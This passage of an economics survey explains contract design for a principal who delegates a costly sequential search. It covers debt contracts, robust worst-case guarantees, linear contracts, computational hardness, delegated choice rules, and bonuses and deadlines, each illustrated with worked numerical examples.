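The threshold is A's index, 60, not its surplus, 30. Selling A to the agent for its surplus would bring the principal exactly 30. The debt contract brings at least 30 on average with any set of projects, and often more. If the agent also has a Project D, which costs 15 and yields 200 or 0 with equal chance, it tries D before A. The principal then gets 60 if D yields 200 and an average of 30 if D yields 0, which averages 45 overall. This is why Durandard and colleagues regard the debt contract as at least as good as a sale, even when the agent could afford to buy.

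### All the contracts that do equally well

Pure debt is not the only contract that guarantees 30. The main theorem of Durandard and colleagues states that a contract achieves the best possible guarantee exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The agent's pay is never more than the excess of the prize over the known project's surplus, and is zero for any prize below that surplus.
- The agent's expected pay from the known project equals its cost.

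For Project A, this means the contract pays nothing for prizes up to 30, at most 15 for a prize of 45, and exactly 40 for a prize of 100.

Both conditions follow from simple cases. If expected pay on A were below its cost, an agent with only A would not search. If it were above, that agent would earn a rent and the principal would get less than 30. Expected pay on A must therefore equal its cost, so any free project with positive pay ends the search. If the contract paid 20 for a prize of 45, an agent with a free 45 would take the 20 and stop, leaving the principal 25. The first condition rules this out by requiring that the principal keep at least 30 whenever a positive payment ends the search. No linear contract can meet it, because a linear contract pays something for even the smallest prize.

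Contracts that satisfy both conditions can perform very differently when the agent has more than A. One alternative to pure debt pays the agent four-sevenths of everything above 30, which also comes to 40 for a prize of 100. The table compares the principal's average earnings under the two contracts.

| Agent's projects | Total surplus available | All above 60 to the agent | Four-sevenths above 30 to the agent |
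|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| A and a free 50 | 55 | 55 | 38.6 |
| A and a sure 50 that costs 1 | 54.5 | 30 | 38.6 |
| A and D | 100 | 45 | 66.4 |

When the 50 is free, pure debt does better because it gives the agent no incentive to skip A. If the 50 costs even 1 to produce, pure debt does worse, because the agent gets nothing for a 50 and so never produces it. With D, pure debt gives the agent all of the prize above 60, while the other contract gives the principal a share of that amount.

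*Robust Contracting for Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, shows that pure debt is sometimes the only contract with the best guarantee that also leads to an efficient search, whatever other projects the agent has. This holds if the known project's worst prize is at least as large as its index. A free, certain prize of 50 meets this condition, but A does not. When the known project is a sure 50, an owner would not open a project with an index below 50 either, so the threshold does not discourage any search worth doing.

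### Choosing among them

The 2025 paper derives several familiar kinds of contract by adding one complication at a time. These contracts are easier to illustrate with a known project that has more than two outcomes. Let Project C cost 10 and yield 0, 40, 80 or 120 with equal probability. Its average prize is 60, its surplus 50 and its index 80. Each of the following contracts guarantees the principal 50.

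| Contract | Pay for 80 | Pay for 120 | Average pay on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure debt: everything above 80 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| Debt plus equity: 40% of everything above 50 | 12 | 28 | 10 |
| Capped: everything above 50, but at most 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

If the agent can try each project as often as it likes, pure debt is the best contract. An agent with only C then keeps trying until it gets 120, which on average takes four attempts and costs 40. The agent is paid 40 and the principal collects 80. The guarantee rises from 50 to 80, C's index, because C is worth 80 to someone who can repeat it. To reach this higher guarantee, a contract must pay nothing for prizes up to 80 and no more than the excess over 80 for larger prizes. Expected pay on a single attempt must still cover the cost of 10, and paying the full excess is only just enough. Debt plus equity falls well short of this guarantee,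 since an agent with a free project worth 51 would collect 0.4 and stop.

Debt plus equity becomes useful when the principal can divert value before sharing it with the agent, for instance by booking some of the revenue under another product. Under pure debt, the agent gets every unit above 80, so the principal gains by diverting those units even if diversion destroys most of their value. If the agent gets only 40 per cent above the threshold, the principal keeps 60 per cent of each unit without diverting it, and has no reason to divert as long as diversion destroys at least 40 per cent. The agent's share above the threshold must therefore be no larger than the fraction that diversion destroys.

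Publishing contracts are similar. According to the 2024 version, an author who receives an advance against royalties earns royalties only after sales pass an agreed level. Above that level, the author usually gets a percentage of the revenue rather than all of it, so the contract is closer to debt plus equity than to pure debt.

Capping pay helps when the agent dislikes risk. Suppose the agent's utility from a payment is its square root, and working on C lowers its utility by 2. Paying only when C yields 120 would require a payment of 64, which costs the principal 16 on average. Paying the same amount for 80 and 120 requires only 16 each time, or 8 on average. Spreading pay over 40 as well would cost even less if C were the only project, but an agent that could get 40 without effort would then hand that over and stop. The principal therefore keeps the threshold and makes pay as flat as possible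 above it.

### Why more elaborate contracts do not help

Durandard and colleagues show that the principal cannot raise the guarantee by paying according to which project produced the prize. The agent may have only project A, in which case the principal can collect at most 30, which the debt contract already guarantees.

The same reasoning applies to other refinements. Durandard and colleagues consider letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts, which might reveal what projects it has, and letting it present several prizes so that the principal can pick one. Neither helps, and nor do random contracts, because no scheme can extract more than 30 from an agent whose only project is worth 30.

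These refinements cannot improve the worst case, but they may still earn the principal more when the agent has better projects.

### When the agent can choose only once

The theorem contrasts with a well-known result in favour of linear contracts. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, also studied a principal who knows some of the agent's options and judges a contract by its worst case. But his agent takes a single action and cannot try another after seeing the result. In that setting, the best guarantee always comes from paying the agent a fixed share of output.

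Suppose the agent can choose only one project and gets 63 per cent of the prize. Choosing A would net it 11.6 on average, so it will choose another project only if that would net it at least as much. Even without knowing the alternative, the principal knows that the agent must expect at least 11.6 in pay. The principal gets 37 for every 63 that the agent gets, so it can expect at least 37/63 of 11.6, or about 6.75.

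Carroll's formulas give this as the best possible guarantee. The best share is the square root of the ratio of the cost to the expected prize, here √(20/50), and the guarantee is (√50 − √20)². The share is the same 63 per cent as with sequential search, but the guarantee is half as large, because an agent who can search sequentially can try something else without giving up A.

Nonlinear contracts do no better than linear ones because the agent may be able to exploit any bend in the payment schedule with an unknown action. Carroll proves this geometrically by plotting the agent's pay against the prize and marking each possible action by its average prize and average pay. These points lie on the curve or between parts of it. Carroll takes the point that is worst for the principal among those that pay the agent at least as much as the known action would, and draws a straight line through it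 that lies on or above the whole curve. A contract that follows this line pays at least as much as the old one for every prize, so the agent still expects at least as much as before, and the principal's worst case is no worse. If the line pays something for a prize of zero, the principal can subtract that amount from every payment without changing the agent's choice.

A debt contract can leave the principal with very little. Suppose the agent keeps everything above 37, so that it still gets 63 for a success with A, and also has a free gamble with a 2 per cent chance of 1,000. The gamble is worth 19.3 to the agent, compared with 11.6 from A. If the agent can choose only one project, it takes the gamble, and the principal gets 37 one time in fifty, or 0.74 on average. Under the 63 per cent share, the agent would also choose the gamble, but the principal would get 7.35 on average.

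If the agent can search, the same gamble is good for the principal. Under the debt contract with a threshold of 60, the agent tries the gamble first because it is free. It fails 98 per cent of the time, and the agent then opens A, as it would have done anyway. The principal averages 30.6 instead of 30. A risky project can displace a good one when the agent has only one choice, but in sequential search it displaces nothing if it fails. The threat to the principal in sequential search comes from safe projects that end the search early.

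A linear contract is usually not the best choice for a principal who knows every option. In the first section's example with three levels of effort, Dütting and colleagues calculate that the best fixed share earns the principal 3 instead of 3.5. But Carroll's result holds even if the principal fears only one additional action, provided that it could be any action, and a version of it holds if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output. Offering a menu of contracts doesn't help in his model. Choosing the contract at random can, but Peng and Tang prove in *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) that the best random contract is still linear.

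### Does debt encourage excessive risk?

Debt encourages risk-taking, because someone who keeps everything above a threshold and loses nothing below it will prefer a risky project to a steady one of equal or even greater value. This is the standard complaint about debt, but in the model of Durandard and colleagues it is largely what the principal wants, since good search also tries risky projects early and safe ones late. The agent pays for its own attempts, so it avoids gambles that are too expensive. Its failures cost the principal nothing, because the remaining projects can still be tried.

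The defence depends on those features of the model. An agent with time for only one attempt is in the same position as the agent in Carroll's model. Under the threshold of 60, such an agent expects to earn nothing from A and 18.8 from the 2 per cent chance of 1,000, so it chooses the gamble and the principal receives 1.2 on average. A budget that runs out after a few attempts causes a milder version of the same problem.

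The agent must also be unable to gamble with a prize it has already found. In the model, a prize stays available while the search continues. Suppose instead that the agent holds a result worth 50 and could stake it on a 10 per cent chance of 100, for example by rebuilding a working prototype in a way that will probably ruin it. Under the threshold of 60, the agent earns nothing by keeping the 50 and 4 on average by gambling, so it gambles. The principal's expected payoff falls from 50 to 6. Similarly, an agent who spends the principal's money on each attempt has no reason to avoid gambles that cost more than they are worth.

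The best contract also depends on how bad the available gambles can be. In *Contracting with Unknown Technologies*, Antić (2021) studies an entrepreneur who makes a single choice of technology and effort, and an investor who can rule out sufficiently bad technologies. In his example, a project earns 0, ½ or 1, and the investor needs a guaranteed expected payoff of 1/48. If any technology is possible, the best contract gives the investor a 25 per cent share, and the entrepreneur puts in half of the ideal effort. If the investor can be sure that the chance of earning nothing is at most five in six, the best contract is a debt of 1/8, and effort rises to 60 per cent of the ideal. When the limit on that chance is between these two cases, the best contract can combine debt with a share. So debt can be best even without sequential search, if the principal has reason to think that very bad gambles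 are unavailable.

### Projects that the agent leaves unopened

A drawback of the threshold is that the agent ignores any costly project whose index is below the known project's. In the earlier table, a project that yields a sure 50 at a cost of 1 would add 24.5 to the total surplus as a fallback for A, but under pure debt the agent never produces it. Durandard and colleagues treat such unexplored projects separately, since an owner would often want to open them after the known project disappoints.

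Lowering the threshold would make the agent willing to pursue these projects again, but the agent might then take them first and never open A. This happened in the same table under the contract that pays four-sevenths of everything above 30. The agent produced the 50 and stopped, although A followed by the 50 would have been worth much more.

### Several known projects and several agents

Once the principal knows about a second project, it can usually no longer guarantee itself the full surplus. Suppose it knows that the agent has both A and a project that yields 50 for certain at a cost of 5. An owner of both would try A first and fall back on the second, for an expected surplus of 52.5. If the agent had no other projects, a contract that paid 40 for a prize of 100 and 5 for a prize of 50 would give the principal all 52.5. But an agent who also had a project that yields 50 at no cost would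 submit that prize, collect 5 and stop, leaving the principal with 45. The principal could refuse to pay for a prize of 50, but then the agent would not try the project that costs 5.

A debt contract with a threshold of 45, designed around the second project alone, guarantees 45. Durandard and colleagues note that with several known projects the best contract may mix debt and equity. Paying by project would also help here, though it doesn't when the principal knows only A. If the contract paid 5 for a 50 from the known source and nothing for a 50 from anywhere else, the free 50 would no longer end the search.

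The difficulty disappears if the two known projects belong to different agents. Durandard and colleagues propose that the principal approach agents one at a time, in descending order of the index of each agent's known project. Each agent gets a debt contract whose threshold is that index. After each agent presents a prize, the principal stops if the best prize so far exceeds the index of the next agent's known project, and otherwise moves on. The principal thus runs a Weitzman search over agents, while each agent runs one over projects.

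If one agent has A and another has the sure 50, their thresholds are 60 and 45. The principal starts with the first agent and gets 60 if A succeeds. If the first agent finds nothing, the principal turns to the second, who produces the 50 and receives 5. The principal gets 52.5 on average, which is the full surplus. An extra free 50 no longer does any harm. If the first agent has it, that agent is paid nothing for it and still tries A, and the principal keeps the whole 50 if A fails.

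### Ties and the worst case

Under pure debt, an agent with only A is indifferent between searching and staying idle. Durandard and colleagues, like Carroll, assume that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Carroll defends this assumption by treating a contract as a payment rule plus a recommended action, which the agent follows if no other action would leave it better off.

A principal who does not want to rely on this assumption to get A opened can lower the threshold from 60 to 58. The agent then expects to gain 1 by opening A, and the guarantee falls only from 30 to 29. The assumption matters more when the agent also has a free 50. The principal gets the 55 in the table only if the agent, after failing at A, fetches the 50 and hands it over for nothing. If the agent doesn't, the principal averages 30.

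The worst case may also be a poor guide. Under pure debt, the worst possible agent has no project beyond the one the principal already knows, and few principals would hire an agent they expected to be so limited. A principal with even a rough idea of which projects the agent has can use it to choose among the contracts that share the best guarantee. Suppose it thinks the agent is equally likely to have a free 50 or Project D alongside A. Pure debt then earns the principal 50 on average, if the agent hands over the free 50 when A fails, while paying the agent four-sevenths of everything above 30 earns the principal about 52.5. If the free 50 is four times as likely as D, pure debt earns 53 and the other contract about 44.

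## Designing the contract when all the projects are known

A principal who knows the cost and possible prizes of every project can calculate what any contract will earn on average, and so no longer needs to plan for the worst case. Finding the best contract is still hard because the agent has so many possible actions. In an ordinary contract problem, the agent chooses from a short list of actions, so the principal can find the cheapest way to induce each one and pick the most profitable. In a search problem, each action is a complete search plan. An agent can open ten projects in 3,628,800 orders, and each order allows many rules for when to stop.

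The principal also cannot set each payment separately. Raising the payment for a prize can raise the induced index of every project that might yield it, which may move those projects ahead of others. It can also make the agent stop sooner once it has that prize. A payment for one project therefore affects how often the principal receives every other project's prizes.

### An agent who cares only about pay

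The solution is simple if the agent cares only about pay and the principal can see which project produced the prize. Hoefer and colleagues prove that the principal should give each project its own debt contract, with that project's index as the threshold. For Project A and the project that costs 5 and always yields 50, these contracts set the payments at 40 and 5, as in the previous section. The principal then earns 52.5 on average, as much as from searching in person.

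The pay just covers each project's cost on average, so the agent earns no rent. The agent gets paid only when a prize exceeds its project's index, which is also when a searcher following Weitzman's rule would stop.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers. Every induced index is zero, so the agent has no reason of its own to start with A. If it starts with the 50, it collects 5 and stops, leaving the principal 45. Adding small premiums, so that the agent gets 42 for the 100 and 6 for the 50, raises the induced indices to 2 and 1. The agent then strictly prefers to start with A, and the principal still averages 51.

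### An agent with favourites

Hoefer and colleagues also consider an agent who benefits from some prizes regardless of what the principal pays, such as an estate agent whose firm gives a bonus for selling certain houses. In an ordinary contract problem, the principal can treat such a benefit as a reduction in the cost of the action. That doesn't work in a search, because the agent benefits only from the prize they hand over but bears the cost of every project they try.

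Suppose the agent has two projects, F and G. Each costs the agent 10 to try and succeeds half of the time. A success with F is worth 100 to the principal and 30 to the agent. A success with G is worth 60 to the principal and 40 to the agent. For projects that either succeed or yield nothing, the induced index is the payment plus the agent's own benefit, minus the cost divided by the chance of success. Without a payment, the index is 10 for F and 20 for G, so the agent starts with G and tries F only if G fails. The principal prefers the opposite order and can offer a payment for a success with F.

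| Pay for a success with F | Index of F | Index of G | Agent tries first | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | G | 55 |
| 9 | 19 | 20 | G | 52.75 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | F | 60 |
| 14 | 24 | 20 | F | 58 |

A payment of 9 is wasted, because the agent searches as before and the principal pays more when F succeeds. At 10 the two indices tie, the agent switches to the principal's preferred order, and the principal's average rises to 60. Any amount above 10 is wasted.

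The principal therefore needs to consider only payments that make one project's index equal to another's. For projects of this kind, the algorithm of Hoefer and colleagues first adds enough pay to raise any negative index to zero, since the agent would otherwise never try the project. It then takes the projects in descending order of index. For each one, it compares leaving the index unchanged with raising it to each level already set for an earlier project, and keeps the option that earns the principal the most.

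For example, suppose we add a Project H that also costs 10 and succeeds half of the time. A success is worth 80 to the principal and 25 to the agent, so its index is 5. The algorithm leaves G's index at 20 and raises F's to 20, as in the table. The principal then earns 70 on average if H's index stays at 5 and 68.75 if it is raised to 20, so the contract offers no payment for H. Hoefer and colleagues prove that the algorithm never needs to revisit an earlier decision. With ten projects, it compares at most 55 levels instead of millions of orders.

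Contracts are harder to design when projects have more than one possible prize, and the best contract may pay differently for identical projects. Suppose the agent has ten projects that each cost it 0.1. Each has a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 3 to the principal and nothing to the agent, and a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth 2 to the agent and nothing to the principal. Otherwise it yields nothing. If the agent finds the principal's prize, a payment of 1 is just enough to make it stop and hand the prize over. Without the payment, the agent keeps looking for its own prize and hands over the principal's only if it runs out of projects first.

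Early in the search, the payment is worth making because the agent will probably find its own prize if it carries on. With three or fewer projects left to try, the principal does better to pay nothing and risk the agent finding its own prize. The best contract therefore pays 1 for a prize from any of six projects and nothing for one from the other four.

Hoefer and colleagues found an efficient method for identical projects with a single prize that the principal values. They leave open whether an efficient method exists for the general case, in which the agent has favourites and the projects differ and have several valuable prizes.

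### When the principal sees only the prize

In *Sequential Contracts*, Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2024) study a principal who sees the prize but not which project it came from. Their examples include a freelance data scientist who tries several models and shows the client only the best one. The agent has no preference of its own among the projects, so it faces Weitzman's problem with payments in place of prizes.

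The principal can lose a good deal by not knowing which project produced a result. Suppose the agent has A, which costs 20, and a version of A that costs 30. If the principal could tell them apart, it would pay 40 for a 100 from A and 60 for a 100 from the costlier version, and would earn 40 on average. Now suppose it must pay the same amount for any 100. If it offers 40, the agent tries only A. If it offers 60, the agent tries both, but the principal overpays for A. Either way, the principal earns 30 on average.

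Ezra et al. and Hoefer et al. both proved that a principal who uses only linear contracts can find the best share in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of projects and prizes. As the agent's share rises, every induced index rises, but the agent changes its plan only when two indices cross, an index crosses a prize, or an index reaches zero. Between those points, a larger share pays the agent more without changing its plan.

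When the projects are A and one that yields a sure 50 at a cost of 5, only four agent's shares between 0 and 100 per cent need checking. Shares of 10, 40, 70 and 80 per cent earn the principal 45, 30, 22.5 and 15 respectively. The best linear contract therefore pays the agent 10 per cent, and the agent takes the sure 50 and never tries A. Getting the agent to start with A would take a 70 per cent share, which costs the principal far more than the better search is worth.

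The loss from using a fixed share can be much larger. Ezra and colleagues construct cases in which it grows in proportion to the number of projects, even with only three possible outcomes. One outcome is failure, and the other two are kinds of success that are equally valuable to the principal. The projects that cost more per success produce the first kind more often, so a contract that pays the full value of the first kind and almost nothing for the second covers each project's cost almost exactly. A fixed share must pay the same for both kinds, so a share large enough for the costly projects overpays for the cheap ones. With ten projects, the principal earns about three times as much from the better contract. This is consistent with a general result, reported by Dütting and colleagues, that linear contracts do badly only when there are many actions and both their costs and their expected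 rewards vary widely.

For unrestricted contracts, Ezra and colleagues give a polynomial-time method if the number of possible prizes is fixed. They treat each contract as a point in space, with one coordinate for each payment. Flat boundaries divide the space into regions in which the agent's best plans stay the same, and at least one corner where boundaries meet is an optimal contract. The principal can therefore find an optimal contract by checking every corner, but the number of corners grows very quickly with the number of prizes. It is not known whether a fast method exists for many prizes.

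When the agent hands over several results at once, such as a diversified set of investments, even working out what a fixed share will earn can be hard, as Pashkovich, Skitsko and Xing (2026) show in *Sequential Linear Contracts on Matroids*. The principal needs to know how likely each project is to add something to what the agent has already found. This is easy to calculate if the only restriction is on how many results the agent may hand over. Under some more complicated restrictions, it is as hard as calculating the probability that a network with unreliable links stays connected, which nobody knows how to do efficiently.

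### When projects are correlated

All these methods assume that the result of one project carries no information about the others. If a failure makes other failures more likely, Weitzman's rule no longer applies. Ezra and colleagues prove that finding a contract within any constant factor of the best is then NP-hard, even when a project can only succeed or fail. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the principal even 1 per cent of what the best contract would earn.

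The proof uses one project that is certain to succeed but costs nearly as much as the prize is worth, and many cheap projects that each succeed only in certain circumstances. If a small group of cheap projects covers all the circumstances without overlapping, the principal can offer the agent three-quarters of the prize. If the cheap projects overlap too much, the agent won't find them worth trying at any share the principal would want to offer, and the principal must give up almost the whole prize to get the expensive one done. Telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, and any method that reliably found a nearly optimal contract would tell them apart, so finding such a contract is NP-hard too. This result concerns the hardest cases, and a principal with only a few projects can still compare all the search plans directly.

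### Accepting or refusing instead of paying

Some principals cannot pay for results. A regulator, for example, can approve or reject a proposed merger but cannot pay the companies to propose a better one. Armstrong and Vickers (2010), in *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, analyse a principal who announces in advance which projects it will allow. The principal can check the project the agent chooses but does not know what else was available. The agent searches because it benefits from the project itself. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, collects later work on rules for which projects to allow.

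Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, asked how much the principal loses by relying on such a rule. In their first model, the agent examines a fixed number of independently drawn candidates and proposes one. Each candidate may be worth different amounts to the principal and the agent. The principal commits to accepting any candidate worth more to it than some threshold. With the right threshold, the principal receives on average at least half of what it would get by choosing the best candidate itself, whatever the agent's preferences. To set this threshold, the principal needs to know how many candidates the agent will examine and how its own values are distributed, but not what the candidates are worth to the agent.

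The proof is short. Set the threshold so that at least one candidate passes half of the time. A principal who chose for itself would get, on average, no more than the threshold plus the sum of each candidate's average excess over it. Under delegation, some candidate passes half of the time, which is worth at least half of the threshold. In addition, if only one candidate passes, the agent has to propose it, and the principal gets its full excess. For any given candidate, the chance that no other passes is at least one half, so the principal also gets at least half of every average excess. (If values come in lumps, it may have to choose between accepting and refusing candidates exactly at the threshold.)

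The same argument proves a prophet inequality, a result about a gambler who sees offers one at a time and must take or leave each one. A gambler who takes the first offer that meets a well-chosen threshold gets, on average, at least half as much as a prophet who sees every offer in advance. In delegation, the agent's favourite acceptable candidate replaces the first acceptable offer.

The guarantee rises to about 63 per cent if a candidate's value to the principal is unrelated to its value to the agent and both vary continuously. If the principal can also see the agent's benefit, it can set a higher threshold for candidates that benefit the agent more. With many candidates, this raises the guarantee to nearly 75 per cent.

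In a second model, the agent must pay to find out whether each option is feasible. Kleinberg and Kleinberg have the principal accept only options whose index, calculated from the principal's value, is above a threshold. This again guarantees at least half the value of the best search, even after subtracting the agent's costs from the principal's payoff. The proof applies the same argument to prizes capped at their index, as in the first section. It assumes that a feasible option is good for both sides and that the agent's benefit from each option covers the cost of trying it. If the agent can test only a limited number of options, the guarantee falls to about 32 per cent.

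Kleinberg and Kleinberg also show that more elaborate exchanges of messages cannot improve on a fixed list of acceptable proposals, but they assume that the principal can verify what a proposal is worth. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (2025) considers an agent who may misreport a proposal's worth and a principal who pays for inspections.

### Who bears the cost of searching

The guarantee with search costs depends on each option having only one good outcome. *Delegated Pandora's Box* (Bechtel, Dughmi and Patel, 2022) shows that without this assumption the principal may get almost nothing. In one version of the paper's example, there are 100 projects. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 100 to the principal and, independently, a one-in-20,000 chance of being worth 20,000 to the agent. Trying a project costs each side 0.995.

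A project is worth 1 to the agent on average, barely more than the cost. If the principal refuses results that are worthless to it, the agent's average benefit falls to 0.01 and the agent does not search. If the principal accepts them, the agent keeps looking for its own prize even after finding the principal's, which raises the costs for both. The principal does best by allowing a single project, which is worth about 0.005 to it. If the principal searched for itself, it would gain about 0.32. As the number of projects grows, the share the principal can secure shrinks in inverse proportion.

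Having the principal bear all the costs doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent then has no reason to stop searching. Bechtel and colleagues find that if the principal can decide how to split the cost of each project, it can secure a constant share of the value it would get from doing the search itself. That share is at least one-eighth when the agent hands over one result. They set the agent's part of the cost equal to the agent's expected benefit from acceptable results, or to the full cost if that is lower.

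In the example, the principal would accept only prizes of 100 and charge the agent 0.01 of the 0.995 per attempt. The agent is then indifferent between searching and stopping. If the agent searches until it finds a 100, the principal averages about 0.95, which is more than the principal would earn alone because the agent bears part of the cost.

But the split has to be exact. If the agent's part is 0.011, it does not search. If it is 0.009, the agent gains a little from every attempt and keeps searching after finding a 100, so the principal pays for almost all 100 projects and loses about 35 on average. Bechtel and colleagues prove that a principal who knows nothing about the agent's benefits cannot secure any constant share by splitting costs. Hoefer and colleagues point out that the principal must also be able to see which projects the agent tries.

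### What payment adds

A principal who can pay for results does not need to see the attempts. In the same example, it can let the agent bear the full cost of 0.995 per attempt, accept only prizes of 100, and pay 98.6 for one. An attempt then brings the agent 0.996 on average, so it searches. Once it has a 100, another attempt would bring only 0.01, so it stops. The principal keeps 1.4 from a success and averages about 0.89. Overpaying slightly does much less harm than getting the cost split wrong, since a payment of 99 still leaves the principal about 0.63.

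Payment also lets the principal change the order of search without ruling out any project. In a simplified version of another example from Bechtel and colleagues, the agent has a safe project that is free to try and worth 10 to each side, and a long shot that costs the agent 0.01 to try. The long shot succeeds one time in a hundred, and success is worth 1,000 to the principal and 5 to the agent. Without payment, if the principal accepts both projects, the agent always proposes the safe one and the principal gets 10. If the principal accepts only the long shot, it also averages 10. If it searched in person, it would average about 19.9.

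If the principal pays 6 for a success with the long shot, the agent is willing to try it before falling back on the safe project. The principal then averages 19.84. It could also get the agent to try the long shot by accepting the safe project only 40 per cent of the time, but would then average only about 14. Bechtel and colleagues leave open how much random acceptance can help in general.

The drawback of payment is that the principal needs to know how much the agent values its favourite projects. With F and G, the payment of 10 raised the principal's average from 55 to 60. If the agent values a success with G at 45 instead of 40, it still starts with G despite the payment. The principal then averages 52.5, less than if it had offered nothing.

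## Bonuses and deadlines for repeated draws

A recruiter who draws candidates one after another from the same source, such as a local labour market, only has to decide when to stop. If the principal knows the source and the agent pays for its own draws, a very simple contract leads the agent to stop at the right time.

Suppose prizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each draw costs the agent 0.02. If the searcher already has a prize of r, another draw has a probability of 1 − r of being higher, and when it is higher, the average improvement is (1 − r)/2. The expected gain is (1 − r)²/2, which equals the cost of 0.02 when r is 0.8. A principal who did the searching would therefore stop at the first prize above 0.8.

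To get the agent to do the same, the principal can pay 0.1 for any prize above 0.8 and nothing for anything else. One draw in five succeeds, so each draw earns the agent 0.02 on average, which just covers the cost of the draw. Once the agent has a prize above 0.8, more draws cannot raise its pay, so it stops. Prizes above 0.8 average 0.9, which leaves the principal 0.8 after the bonus. The principal would get the same amount by searching itself, and the agent earns no rent.

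Ulbricht points out that infinitely many other payment schedules lead to the same stopping point, including a debt contract with a threshold of 0.8. An advantage of the flat bonus is that the agent bears no risk about how far above 0.8 the prize will be. Raising the bonus to 0.11 gives the agent a positive reason to search, costs the principal only 0.01 more, and doesn't change the stopping point. A fixed share does much worse. The best one gives the agent about 15 per cent, and the agent then stops at the first prize above 0.48, leaving the principal with an average of 0.63.

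### Deadlines when the principal funds the search

Now suppose the agent has no money, and the 0.02 is cash the principal must advance for each draw, such as a buyer's travel expenses. The agent could pocket the advance and report a bad draw. The flat bonus of 0.1 no longer works, because an agent who finds a good prize gives up all future advances.

Lewis (2012) found in *A theory of delegated search for the best alternative* that the best contract under hidden action sets performance deadlines and pays bonuses for early completion. The example with advances produces the same pattern. Suppose the principal funds at most six draws and asks for a prize above 0.6, which each draw has a 40 per cent chance of yielding. On the sixth draw, a bonus of 0.05 is worth 0.02 on average, as much as the agent would gain by pocketing the advance. On the fifth, an agent that succeeds gives up the 0.02 it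 could expect from the sixth, so the bonus has to be 0.07. The bonus rises by another 0.02 for each earlier draw.

| Draw | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for a prize above 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The falling bonus also discourages the agent from reporting a find late. Waiting one period lets the agent pocket another 0.02 but reduces the bonus by the same amount.

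At the outset the agent expects to earn 0.12, which is what it could make by pocketing all six advances. Each draw the principal promises to fund adds 0.02 to this rent, but a later draw takes place only if all the earlier ones fail. The sixth draw takes place about 8 per cent of the time and then creates an average surplus of 0.3, so it is worth about 0.023 in advance. A seventh would be worth 0.014, less than the rent it would add. The principal averages about 0.6 under this contract. Holding out for 0.8 would require ten draws and reduce that average to about 0.51.

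Bad luck therefore leaves the agent with fewer attempts and a smaller bonus. About one time in twenty, all six draws fail and the search ends, even though a seventh draw with a bonus of 0.05 would bring the principal 0.28 on average. The principal has to refuse the seventh draw because an agent who expected it would find the earlier bonuses too small and pocket the advances instead of searching.

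Lewis also found that the principal's ability to delegate depends on the agent's luck and initial resources. In the example, an agent with 0.12 of its own could give back the whole rent by paying that sum at the start. An agent who pays for its own draws has none of the principal's money to pocket, but a run of bad draws can use up its own funds and leave it dependent on the principal's money.

The principal can set a deadline for finding "a prize above 0.6" only if the contract can define such a prize. Lewis found that if the contract cannot specify performance at all, the principal should instead have an option to buy the result.

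### When the deadline is not credible

In *Search Agency*, Lewis and Ottaviani (2008) study a principal who cannot commit to the refusal. The principal and agent sign a series of short contracts, renegotiating each time, because the managers who make promises soon move to other posts and cannot bind their successors. The agent has no wealth and secretly chooses how hard to search.

Without long-term promises, pay can depend on the best find so far but not on how long it took. The principal cannot credibly threaten to dismiss an unlucky agent or to pay less for a late find. The search is slower than one the principal would conduct itself and stops at a lower standard. Losing the deadline can also be expensive. In the example with advances, at an interest rate of 5 per cent per period, an agent who could go on pocketing advances forever would need a bonus of about 0.45 for a prize above 0.6,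 three times the largest bonus in the table.

In Lewis and Ottaviani's model, a find can also change the agent's willingness to keep working. Some finds make the rest of the search cheaper, so the agent needs less encouragement and the principal lowers the reward for finishing. Others make the unfinished project more rewarding to work on, for instance because the agent enjoys using a more advanced technology. The principal then has to offer a larger reward for finishing because the agent is in less of a hurry to do so.

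This matters most when the principal cannot see the agent's progress. If finds make further search cheaper, the principal can pay for each one the agent reports, just enough to offset the lower reward later. The agent then reports every find, and the principal does as well as if it had observed the search. If finds instead make the agent less eager to finish, an agent who has already finished may report only partial progress and wait for the reward to rise. The principal suspects this and raises the reward slowly. Lewis and Ottaviani link this behavior to the delays and cost overruns common in contract research.

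### When only the agent knows the source

The problem in Ulbricht's model is that the agent knows how good the source is and the principal doesn't. Both sides have as much cash as they need. Suppose the source is equally likely to be the good one from the base case or a poor one. With the poor source, three-quarters of draws are worthless and the rest are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first-best search of the poor source stops at 0.6. One draw in ten is above 0.6, so the matching bonus is 0.2.

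If the principal can count the draws, it can pay the agent 0.02 for each one. The agent then breaks even whatever the source and however long it searches, so it has no reason to lie about the source or stop at the wrong point. If the principal knows the source but can't see the draws, it can offer the bonus that matches that source. In both cases the principal averages 0.7, the first best.

Both solutions fail when the principal can do neither. An agent with the good source can call it poor, find a prize above 0.6 at an average cost of 0.05, and collect the bonus of 0.2. Lying earns the agent 0.15, so an honest agent with the good source must earn at least that much. The principal can reduce this rent by lowering the target for the poor source, because an easier target needs a smaller bonus and so makes lying less profitable.

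| | If the source is good | If the source is poor | Principal's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal knows the source | 0.10 for a prize above 0.8 | 0.20 for a prize above 0.6 | 0.70 |
| Agent chooses, first-best targets | 0.25 for a prize above 0.8 | 0.20 for a prize above 0.6 | 0.625 |
| Agent chooses, best targets | 0.21 for a prize above 0.8 | 0.15 for a prize above 0.47 | 0.635 |

The agent now stops searching the poor source too early, while the search of the good one is unaffected. With a continuous range of sources, Ulbricht finds that search stops too early for every source except the very best. If a source is bad enough or unlikely enough, the principal should let the agent draw once and hand over whatever turns up. Every agent can do that equally well, so the agent earns no rent.

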